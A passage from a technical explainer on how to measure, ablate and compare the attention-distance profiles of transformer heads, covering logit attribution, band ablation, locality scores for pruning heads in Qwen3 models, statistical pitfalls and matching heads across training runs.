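$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\|f\|\big] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|f\|\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\|f\|\big)$$

In a long text, nearly every token is a key at nearly every offset, so the average length hardly varies with distance. Any change in the profile's shape therefore comes mainly from the covariance. For ordinary words in BERT, the correlation is close to zero, so excluding sinks and punctuation might remove most of this effect. However, the correlations pool all of the model's heads, and individual heads may differ.

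A value-weighted profile still ignores direction, so it counts opposite vectors in full even though they cancel.

### Attributing the output to each source token

To take direction into account, we can measure how much each source token raises or lowers the output logit of a particular word $t$:

$$c_{ij}(t) = A_{ij}\; u_t^\top f(x_j)$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector the model uses to compute the output logit of $t$, and the formula treats the model's final normalization as a fixed scaling. The last column of the worked example shows $c_{ij}(t)$. The values of $c_{ij}(t)$ over all source tokens add up exactly to the head's direct contribution to the logit of $t$.

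*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) used this method to study how Pythia-2.8B recalls facts, with 106 prompts such as "LeBron James plays the sport of". Some heads get their contribution mostly from the name, and others mostly from the relation ("plays the sport of"). "Mixed" heads get separate contributions from both, so a single score for a mixed head would combine two sources at different distances. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between mixed heads and the rest is fuzzy.

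Averaging $c_{ij}(t)$ along the diagonals, with $t$ as the correct next word, gives a profile of direct influence. Averaging the positive and negative contributions separately is best, because large contributions could otherwise cancel and leave a flat line at zero.

The method has two limitations. It misses any effect that passes through later layers, so a previous-token head that supplies an induction head could have a profile near zero. It also attributes influence to a position rather than a word, so in the Zambia example it would attribute all the influence to the "a".

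### Removing attention in one band of offsets

Ablation can capture indirect effects as well. To get an influence profile for one head:

1. Divide the offsets into bands, such as 1, 2–8, 9–64 and 65–512.
2. Run the model on a set of texts and record its prediction loss.
3. Run it again without the head's attention to one band, and record the loss again.
4. Repeat for the other bands.

The influence of a band $B$ is the average increase in loss:

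$$I(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{without } B} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{intact}}\big]$$

The result depends on what happens to the attention that the band used to receive. If we mask the band by setting its logits to minus infinity, the softmax shares that attention among the remaining tokens. Suppose query $i$ gave the band a total weight of $a_i$. Every weight outside the band becomes

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1-a_i}$$

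We could instead set the band's weights to zero after the softmax and leave the others alone. For the head in the worked example, the two methods give very different contributions to the answer:

| Token removed | Other weights unchanged | Other weights rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Offset 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Offset 30 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| First token | 0.44 | 0.98 |

With rescaling, removing the token at offset 1 raises the head's contribution, even though that token contributed slightly in favor of the answer. Removing the first token more than doubles the output, although that token contributed nothing. According to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, a head without its sink adds useless noise to the residual stream, which makes predictions worse. We should therefore keep the sink when we mask distant tokens, because otherwise the damage may come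 from losing the sink.

Leaving the other weights unchanged avoids this problem but can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Suppose a band's contribution in some direction is always between 9 and 11. Only the variation within that range carries information about the text, but setting the contribution to zero also removes the usual level of about 10, and the loss may rise for that reason alone. Replacing the contribution with its average over many texts removes the information but keeps the usual level. If the contribution is sometimes 10 and sometimes −10, however, even the average is abnormal, and it is better to substitute the contribution from another text.

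Ablating a head also requires choosing whether later layers may change their attention in response. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes both options. A full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets all later computation adjust. A pattern-preserving ablation records all attention weights in an intact run and reuses them when the head is missing, so the change can reach later heads only through their value vectors. The two methods gave similar results in that paper. They should differ for a previous-token head in an induction circuit, because its main effect is on where the induction head attends.

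An ablation should also measure the loss, which the test on q:316 and k:329 did not do. It should also include a control of the same size, because removing 100 random heads harmed list copying about as much as removing 100 induction heads.

### Attention mass as a guide to what can be removed

Ghaddar and colleagues ran a large-scale version of band ablation by limiting some heads in Qwen3 models to the most recent 1,024 tokens. One of the methods they compared for choosing these heads uses the histogram of attention mass to pick those with the largest share of their attention inside the window. Their own method ignores attention patterns. It tries different sets of heads and keeps the one that best preserves the model's accuracy at finding hidden facts.

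If attention mass were a reliable measure of influence, the two methods should do about equally well. The table gives their scores on tests of finding hidden facts.

| Share of heads limited | 1.7B model, attention mass | 1.7B model, search | 8B model, attention mass | 8B model, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| 25% | 80.7 | 91.8 | 95.8 | 98.9 |
| 50% | 12.3 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 90.3 |
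| 75% | 10.6 | 58.0 | 22.6 | 72.7 |

Attention mass is a reasonable guide for choosing a quarter of the heads in the larger model, but it fails badly for choosing half of them in the smaller model. The search has an advantage on these tests because it was tuned on the same kind of task, but it also did better on LongBench, which has more varied tasks. The 8B model originally scored 57.1. With half of its heads limited, it scored 33.0 with attention mass and 41.8 with the search.

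The search also chose different heads at different ratios, and some heads that it limited at 50% kept their full context at higher ratios. Ghaddar and colleagues explain that a head's dependence on distant tokens can change once other heads lose access to those tokens. An influence profile measured by removing attention from one head at a time may therefore not predict the effect of removing it from many heads at once.

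### Pruning local and global heads

Jeon and Ham (2026), in *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, tested whether heads with a long mean attention distance matter more when the relevant information is far away. A diffusion language model starts from a text with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, attending in both directions. Jeon and Ham calculated each head's mean attention distance over all the steps and, within each layer of LLaDA-8B, called the top 25% of heads "global" and the bottom 25% "local". The ranking was stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between texts.

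They then wrote 700 documents with masked tokens in the middle. The evidence needed to fill in those tokens was on both sides, about 5 to 300 tokens away. The intact model was less accurate when the evidence was further away. Zeroing the outputs of the global heads did much more damage than zeroing those of the local heads, and the gap widened with distance. Two other diffusion models gave similar results.

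This is good evidence that mean distance is related to influence. However, the experiment removes whole heads, including their attention to nearby tokens, so it cannot show that the effect came from losing distant attention. Zeroing heads can also disrupt later layers, although the comparison with local heads partly controls for that.

The importance of global heads varied greatly between layers. Jeon and Ham removed them from one layer at a time and ranked the layers by how much performance fell. In a separate experiment, they left all the heads in place and amplified the part of the global heads' output that the local heads' output could not account for. The table gives the scores on Ruler, a long-context benchmark.

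| Layers with amplified global heads | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | LLaDA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2 | 28.0 | 37.6 |
| The 25% most sensitive to removal | 29.5 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| The 25% least sensitive | 23.4 | 25.9 | 37.8 |

Jeon and Ham chose all the heads by the same distance criterion, but strengthening them helped in some layers and did nothing or caused harm in others. A head with a long mean attention distance may therefore have long-range influence, but an ablation is needed to find out whether it does.

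### Cutting the text to nearby tokens

Distant information can still get through when every head is limited to nearby tokens, because it can travel in several steps. If each layer can attend only to offsets 0 to 4, information can move four tokens per layer, or 40 tokens over ten layers. We have to remove the distant text itself to block these routes as well.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this in 2023 to test whether early layers specialize in nearby tokens. They ran a model on texts from the Pile, a large training dataset, and recorded the residual stream at a token. They then ran it on only the last few tokens of the same text and recorded the residual stream again. Residual stream vectors have a large part in common, so the team subtracted the average vector $\mu$ before comparing the two:

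$$\text{similarity} = \cos\big(x_{\text{full}} - \mu,\; x_{\text{cut}} - \mu\big)$$

With five tokens of context, the similarity was much higher in early layers than in later ones. It declined gradually over roughly the first ten layers and then leveled off. But it was below 1 even after the first layer, and ten tokens of context usually did not bring it close to 1 either. The team concluded that early layers have a "soft specialisation" in local processing.

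Early layers add a lot of information from the nearest few tokens. When the team also cut the context to the current token alone, similarity was much lower, even after the first layer. The high similarity in early layers is therefore not simply due to the residual stream still consisting mostly of the current token.

However, most of the fall in similarity occurs in the early layers, for contexts of both five and ten tokens. That could mean information from more than ten tokens back also enters mainly in those layers, in which case nearby and distant attention happen at the same depth. Testing contexts of 50, 100 and 200 tokens would help to settle this, because "local" could reasonably include a whole sentence.

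Tokens also varied widely around the average. When the context was cut to ten tokens, pieces of words and less common words barely changed after the first layer, but punctuation changed substantially. Some of that change may reflect real influence from distant tokens, since commas can carry a summary of the preceding clause, and some may be a side effect of shortening the text. The team notes that a period or newline near the start of a text sometimes becomes a "resting position" with a very long vector, so shortening the text can turn ordinary punctuation into an attention sink.

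### Shifting attention toward function words

Dangal and Shakya suspected that function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) relay information through a text, and that more attention to these tokens would improve predictions. They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention logit of each function token in every head. At the largest setting, $\delta = 2$, attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%.

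| Model | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Up to 5.0 percentage points worse (only two runs) |
| OPT-1.3B | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at longer ones, close to zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does and does not determine it. The experiment supports this only in part. They verified the increase in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, while many of the missing improvements were at 40 to 90. The increase is also surprisingly small. If a query's function tokens already hold a share $S$ of its attention, the bias multiplies their weights by

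$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{1 - S + S e^{\delta}}$$

For $\delta = 2$, an increase of only 24% requires $S$ to be about 0.78. Averaging over many heads and queries complicates this calculation, but the result still raises the question of how far the bias moved attention in most heads. Applying the same bias to every head could also help some heads and harm others, with little net effect.

Their other experiments suggest that function tokens can matter for the information they hold. In OPT-1.3B, replacing all the prepositions in the last 50 tokens lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for replacing the same number of random content words. In GPT-2, inserting commas between content words also did less harm than inserting random words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability by 0.007 and the random words by 0.029. Dangal and Shakya suggest that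 a new comma gives the model another position where it can combine information, whereas the bias only redirects attention to vectors that already exist. But they inserted the random words at random positions, so some of the difference may come from where the tokens were inserted.

They also compared the decline in attention with memory for facts. Each text contained four similar facts about invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The two GPT-2 models they tested scored below chance. The larger models both improved with distance:

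| Distance to the fact | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 tokens | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 tokens | 58.5% | 84.0% |

Attention fell more steeply in LLaMA than in OPT (by 90% between distances 5 and 80, compared with 82%), and LLaMA was also worse at retrieval at long distances. This is what we would expect if attention did matter, but Dangal and Shakya regard the difference between the models as their best evidence that the decline in attention does not predict retrieval. The stronger evidence for their view is that both models became more accurate as attention fell. Even this is uncertain, because moving the target fact further away also changed the spacing between the facts. A better test would keep the spacing fixed and reduce attention only at the target's offset.

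## How can profiles be compared across heads and models?

Two heads can have logit curves at very different heights and still attend in exactly the same way, because adding a constant to all of a query's logits doesn't change the softmax output. Rescaling the logits generally does change it. Here are three invented heads that can attend only to offsets 1 to 4.

| Head | Logits at offsets 1 to 4 | Attention weights |
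|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 4, 2, 0 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 |
| B | 16, 14, 12, 10 | 0.865, 0.117, 0.016, 0.002 |
| C | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.33, 0.27, 0.22, 0.18 |

B is A plus 10, and C is A divided by 10. A good comparison should treat A and B as the same and C as different.

### Standardized interaction strength

To compare pairs of subcomponents across heads, Braun and colleagues standardize the Static Interaction Strength:

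$$Z^h_{c,c'}(\Delta) = \frac{S^h_{c,c'}(\Delta) - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}$$

Here $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the strengths in head $h$ over all pairs and offsets. They argue that differences in average or scale between heads don't matter because each head has its own softmax.

Standardizing wrongly removes differences in scale between heads. If each of the three heads above had a single pair of subcomponents, equally active on every token, standardizing would give all three the same curve, even though head C barely distinguishes between offsets.

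The argument about averages is closer to correct, but it is also incomplete. Standardizing subtracts $\mu_h$ from the strength of each pair, and a pair affects a logit only to the extent that its subcomponents are active. If a pair adds 3 to the logit of every comma and nothing to other tokens, and $\mu_h$ is 1, subtracting the mean reduces the comma's advantage from 3 to 2, which would change the attention weights.

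Subtracting the mean also makes zero represent the head's average strength instead of no effect on the logit. A pair with a strength of 0.5 raises the logit, but its standardized value is negative if the head's mean is 1. The plot of q:316 and k:329 shows weak or negative interactions at larger offsets, but its values are standardized, so some of the negative ones may be positive strengths below the head's average.

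Standardizing preserves the shape of each curve and the order of the pairs within a head, so it can be used to find the pairs that stand out in each head, as Braun and colleagues do. But a pair's standardized value also depends on the other pairs in the head. If a pair adds 4 to the logit in two heads with a mean of 0, its standardized value is 8 in the head where $\sigma_h$ is 0.5 and 2 in the head where $\sigma_h$ is 2.

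To compare strength as well as shape, we can express profiles in logit units by multiplying $S$ by typical activations of the two subcomponents, dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and subtracting the value at a reference offset. A difference of 0.7 between two offsets then means that the pair of subcomponents doubles the odds of attending to one offset over the other, in any head of any model. If only the shape matters, the correlation between two raw curves is enough, because it ignores their average and scale.

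### Measures of shape

Most comparisons use attention weights, which avoid these problems of units. Let $p(\Delta)$ be the share of a head's attention mass at offset $\Delta$, so that the shares add up to 1. Four numbers summarize different features of this profile.

| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Peak offset | $\Delta^* = \arg\max_\Delta p(\Delta)$ | Finding heads that attend at a particular distance |
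| Peak height | $p(\Delta^*)$ | Judging how strongly they do so |
| Entropy | $H(p) = -\sum_\Delta p(\Delta)\log_2 p(\Delta)$ | Telling narrow profiles from wide ones |
| Window share | $C(W) = \sum_{\Delta=0}^{W-1} p(\Delta)$ | Estimating how much attention falls on the last $W$ tokens |

The height of a head's peak and how consistently it falls at the same offset are separate properties. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, calls a head "positional" if its largest weight falls on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. A head that always gives offset 1 a weight of 0.15, and every other offset less, meets this criterion. A head that gives offset 1 a weight of 0.9 for 60% of queries and attends elsewhere for the rest does not, although its average weight at offset 1 is more than three times as high. In the study, every positional head also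 had a high peak, with its largest weight averaging more than 0.8.

Entropy also comes in two versions. One is the entropy of the average profile, and the other is the average entropy of the individual queries. Suppose a head has four queries and puts all its attention on offset 9 for the first, 36 for the second, 63 for the third and 119 for the fourth. The profile has an entropy of 2 bits, but each query has an entropy of 0. For a head that splits its attention evenly among these four offsets every time, both values are 2 bits. If $p_i$ is the distribution of query $i$ over offsets and $p$ is the average of all $n$ of them, the difference

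$$H(p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} H(p_i)$$

measures how much the preferred offset varies between queries. It is 2 bits for the first head and 0 for the second. A large difference is therefore a sign that a head is searching for something and not reading at a fixed distance.

### Distances between whole profiles

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares two profiles $p$ and $q$ offset by offset, using their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

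$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical profiles and 1 for profiles that do not overlap at all.

The earth mover's distance treats the profiles as piles of earth and measures how far, on average, we would have to move each unit to turn one into the other. For offsets, which lie on a line, we can calculate it from the cumulative shares $P(\Delta)$ and $Q(\Delta)$:

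$$\mathrm{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{\Delta} \big|P(\Delta) - Q(\Delta)\big|$$

The result is in tokens, and it is never smaller than the difference between the two mean attention distances.

Take one head that puts all its attention on offset 8 and another that spreads it evenly over offsets 1 to 15.

| Measure | All at offset 8 | Even over offsets 1 to 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 8 | 8 |
| Peak height | 1 | 0.07 |
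| Entropy | 0 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Share at offsets 0 to 7 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Share at offsets 0 to 15 | 1 | 1 |

Entropy separates these heads and mean distance does not, but entropy would be the same if the second head used offsets 101 to 115 instead. The window share depends on where we end the window. The heads differ greatly if it ends at offset 7, but not at all if it ends at offset 15. The last row is still the right measure for someone who only wants to know whether 16 tokens of context are enough.

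To turn the first head's profile into the second's, each fifteenth of the attention must move from offset 8 to its new offset, so the earth mover's distance between them is $\frac{2(1+2+\cdots+7)}{15}$, or about 3.7 tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.82 bits, close to its maximum, because the profiles overlap only at offset 8.

These two distances can disagree sharply. A head that attends only to offset 8 has a divergence of 1 from a head that attends only to offset 9, and also from one that attends only to offset 800. The earth mover's distances are 1 and 792 tokens. The earth mover's distance seems more sensible here, but it doesn't always reflect differences in function. Offsets 1 and 2 are only one token apart, yet in an induction circuit a head at offset 2 would store its record in the wrong place. Heads at offsets 800 and 900 are 100 tokens apart and may well do the same job.

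Replacing each offset $\Delta$ with $\log_2(\Delta+1)$ before computing the earth mover's distance helps, because offsets 1 and 2 are then 0.58 apart and offsets 800 and 900 only 0.17. The replacement also limits the effect of attention sinks, which can inflate the earth mover's distance just as they can inflate the mean distance.

### Can a locality score tell us which heads need distant tokens?

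Ghaddar and colleagues tested two such summaries for choosing the most local heads when they limited heads in Qwen3 models to a 1,024-token window.

The first, distance-conditioned attention mass, is the window share $C(1024)$. The second, answer-centric peak lag, uses only one query per text. (Their "lag" is what we have called the offset.) Each text is about 32,000 tokens long and contains a hidden fact. For each text $x$, they find the offset $\lambda(x)$ at which the last token of the answer attends most strongly. They then take the median over 64 texts and convert it into a score:

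$$s = 1 - \min\left(1,\; \frac{\mathrm{median}_x\,\lambda(x)}{1024}\right)$$

A head that usually peaks at offset 1 has a peak score of 0.999, and any head with a median peak 1,024 or more tokens back has a peak score of 0. The peak and mass scores can differ widely for the same head. If a head gives the previous token 30% of its attention and spreads the other 70% thinly over distant tokens, its peak score is 0.999 but its mass score is about 0.3.

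The table gives accuracy at finding hidden facts when a quarter or half of the heads are limited. It extends the earlier results for attention mass to the ranking by peak and to two larger models.

| Model | Intact | 25%, by mass | 25%, by peak | 50%, by mass | 50%, by peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 92.7 | 80.7 | 22.9 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| 8B | 99.1 | 95.8 | 98.0 | 84.4 | 67.6 |
| 14B | 99.6 | 96.9 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 91.3 |
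| 30B | 99.4 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 50.1 |

Neither ranking is consistently better. In the smallest model, both can be worse than limiting randomly chosen whole layers, which left accuracy at 66.9 for a quarter of the layers and 38.0 for half. Limiting 75% of heads, ranked by peak, left every model's accuracy below 15.

One possible reason is that the mass score averages over every query in a text, while a retrieval head may need distant tokens only when the model writes the answer. If the answer is 10 tokens long in a text of 32,000, those queries make up about 0.03% of the average. A head that attends locally the rest of the time will look almost perfectly local.

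The peak score avoids this problem by using only the answer. But it cannot detect a head that depends on distant tokens anywhere else, and the median hides any behavior that occurs in fewer than half of the texts. Both formulas include the first token, so a previous-token head with a strong attention sink gets a peak score of 0, the same as a retrieval head. This may matter less than it seems, because a 1,024-token window does cut such a head off from its sink.

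Both scores also measure attention, which is an unreliable guide to influence. A third score replaces each attention weight with an estimate of how much it affects the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}}\, A_{ij}\right)^2$$

It then calculates the window share as before. When this score was used to choose which half of the heads to limit, accuracies were 76.4, 89.3, 93.7 and 81.5 in the four models, from smallest to largest. Ghaddar and colleagues' search, which requires much more computation, did only slightly better in the first three (by 0.3 to 1.9 points) and clearly better in the 30B model (by 4.8). Changing what the histogram counts, while keeping its formula, closes most of the accuracy gap between attention mass and the search.

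The advantage is smaller on more varied tasks. On LongBench, again with half the heads limited, the loss-based score beat attention mass by 7.2 points in the 1.7B model but by less than 2 in the 8B and 30B models. In the 14B model, it was 2.7 points worse. All these rankings came from texts with hidden facts, so they may have missed heads that other tasks need.

### Heads that share keys

In many recent models, several query heads share keys and values, a design called grouped-query attention. The smallest of these Qwen3 models has 2 query heads per key head, and the largest has 8. Limiting one head in a group saves no memory unless the others are limited too, so Ghaddar and colleagues averaged the scores within each group and switched whole groups at a time.

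A group's average can hide its one important head. Suppose seven heads in a group have window shares of 0.95 and the eighth, a retrieval head, has 0.10. The group's average is 0.84, so it looks more local than a group of eight heads that all have shares of 0.80, and the ranking would limit the group with the retrieval head first. Averaging cannot be the main reason that attention mass failed, however, because the worst result was in the model with the smallest groups.

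Shared keys also matter for statistics. The 8B model has 36 layers of 32 query heads, or 1,152 in total, but only 288 sets of keys, each shared by four heads. If one set is unusually easy to match at some offset, all four heads may have a peak there. Four similar profiles from heads that share keys are therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than four from different layers.

### What would chance produce?

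Comparisons are only meaningful if the heads receive the same texts, cut to the same length. A head with no preference for any token has an average window share of

$$C(W) \approx \frac{W}{N}\left(1 + \ln\frac{N}{W}\right)$$

in a text of $N$ tokens, where $N$ is larger than $W$. With a 1,024-token window, that is 0.60 for texts of 4,096 tokens and 0.14 for texts of 32,768. A share of 0.5 would mean that a head avoids nearby tokens in the first case and strongly favors them in the second.

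Two models may also split the same text into different tokens. If one averages four characters per token and the other three, an offset of 30 tokens covers about 120 characters in the first and 90 in the second. Converting offsets to characters or words corrects for this at long distances, but a previous-token head should still be identified by its offset of one token in both models.

Random tokens are also useful for checking rankings of heads. In Braun and colleagues' model, head 1 in layer 1 was the clearest previous-token head on both random tokens and natural text.

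To get a baseline for distances between profiles, we can split the texts into two halves, calculate the same head's profile on each, and measure the distance between the two results. Noise will make this distance greater than zero, especially for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats thousands of poorly sampled distant offsets as separate categories. Two heads differ meaningfully only if their profiles are clearly further apart than this baseline.

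Comparisons between sets of heads also need a baseline. Of the heads that Ghaddar and colleagues' search limited at a ratio of 25%, between 26% and 30% kept their full context at a ratio of 50%. That figure would be 50% if the search picked heads at random and 0% if the sets were nested, so the sets are more consistent than chance but far from nested. Repeating the search at the same ratio would show how much of the difference comes from the search itself, which can try only a small fraction of the possible sets.

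They also put the discarded heads back into the larger set, replacing randomly chosen members. In the 8B model at a ratio of 50%, accuracy fell from 90.3 to 79.5. But disturbing any optimized set is likely to make it worse. Swapping in other heads at random would have shown whether the discarded ones were especially harmful.

### Many heads and too many data points

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, criticized studies of BERT for using different scores for different kinds of head, and for often reporting averages without testing whether they were statistically significant. They proposed a single score for all the roles they studied and a hypothesis test to go with it.

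Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 784 heads, so testing every head with a 5% false positive rate would pick out about 39 even if none had the property in question. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00006 here. Searching each head for distant peaks at all 4,501 offsets from 500 to 5,000 produces 3.5 million averages, and the highest will be high partly by luck. Finding peaks on half of the texts and measuring their height on the other half removes this bias.

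Significance tests also require independent observations. Tokens in the same text share a topic and vocabulary, so for a claim about one head, the number of texts is a safer sample size than the number of tokens.

Pairs of heads are a less obvious trap. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, tested whether heads with similar weights attend in similar ways. From each head's query-key matrix, they took the strongest singular value $\lambda_1$ and its query and key directions, $u_1$ and $v_1$. The distance between two heads is

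$$\big\|\lambda_1 u_1 v_1^\top - \lambda_1' u_1' v_1'^\top\big\|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They compared it with the cosine similarity of the heads' attention matrices, averaged over 256 sentences. Across all pairs of the 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B, heads that were further apart attended slightly less similarly. Cho and colleagues describe the correlation as slight but statistically significant.

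If the 130,816 pairs were independent, a correlation as small as 0.006 would be significant at the 5% level. But each head appears in 511 pairs, so one unusual head affects hundreds of data points. A fairer test would shuffle the heads' labels in one of the two sets of measurements, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance gives a value as extreme as the real one.

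The distance measure may also explain the weak correlation. It keeps the scale that Braun and colleagues remove, and differences in scale can outweigh differences in direction. Two heads with unrelated directions are 1.4 apart if each has a singular value of 1, while two heads with identical directions are 4 apart if one has a singular value of 5 and the other 1. The formula also leaves out RoPE's rotation, so it describes only how heads match tokens at offset 0.

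### Matching heads between models

Head 3 in layer 5 of one model has no special relationship to head 3 in layer 5 of another, even if the two models differ only in their random starting weights. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well heads can be matched when the same model is trained again. They trained 26 designs, with 50 runs each for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and 5 runs each for versions of GPT-2 small. For each head $h$ in one model, they looked for the most similar head $h'$ in the same layer of each of the other $n-1$ models and averaged the results:

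$$\text{stability}(h) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\cos\big(A_h(x),\,A^{m}_{h'}(x)\big)$$

Here each attention matrix is treated as one long vector, $m$ runs over the other models, and $D$ is a set of 100 prompts. In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, stability was usually lowest around the middle of the network.

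The high values in early layers are harder to interpret because heads there also resemble one another within a layer more closely than middle-layer heads do. If all eight heads in a layer are alike, each will have a good match in another model, whether or not any specialized head has reappeared.

Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which Bali and colleagues attribute to more variable interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may instead come from the size of the attention matrices. The first token can attend only to itself, so the first rows of any two matrices are identical, and that row makes up a larger share of the matrix in a short prompt. The cosine similarity between a perfect previous-token head and a head that spreads its attention evenly is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, although neither head's behavior has changed. This effect cannot explain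 the dip in the middle layers, which appears when all layers receive the same prompts.

For distance profiles, we could use the same matching procedure with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the earth mover's distance in place of the cosine. This would count two induction heads as similar even on different texts, but it would also match heads that attend at the same distances for different reasons. When models differ in depth, relative depth (the layer number divided by the number of layers) is a better guide to where to look for matching heads than the layer number. Bali and colleagues found that heads from models with different designs cluster by relative depth when their activations are mapped into a shared space.

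Comparing two designs requires several models of each, because training runs differ. With one model per design, the sample size for each design is one, no matter how many heads the models have. Heads in the same model share training data, random starting weights and inputs from earlier layers, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is just 0.1, the 144 heads of a GPT-2 small model provide about as much information about its design as 9 independent heads would.

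The simplest method is to calculate one number per model, such as the median window share or the proportion of heads that peak at offset 1, and compare it across training runs. The seven-model study of previous-token heads did this with one median per model.

The runs should also share training settings, because these can make heads differ between models for reasons unrelated to how the models encode position. Bali and colleagues found that switching to an optimizer with a different form of weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable while leaving prediction error nearly unchanged.
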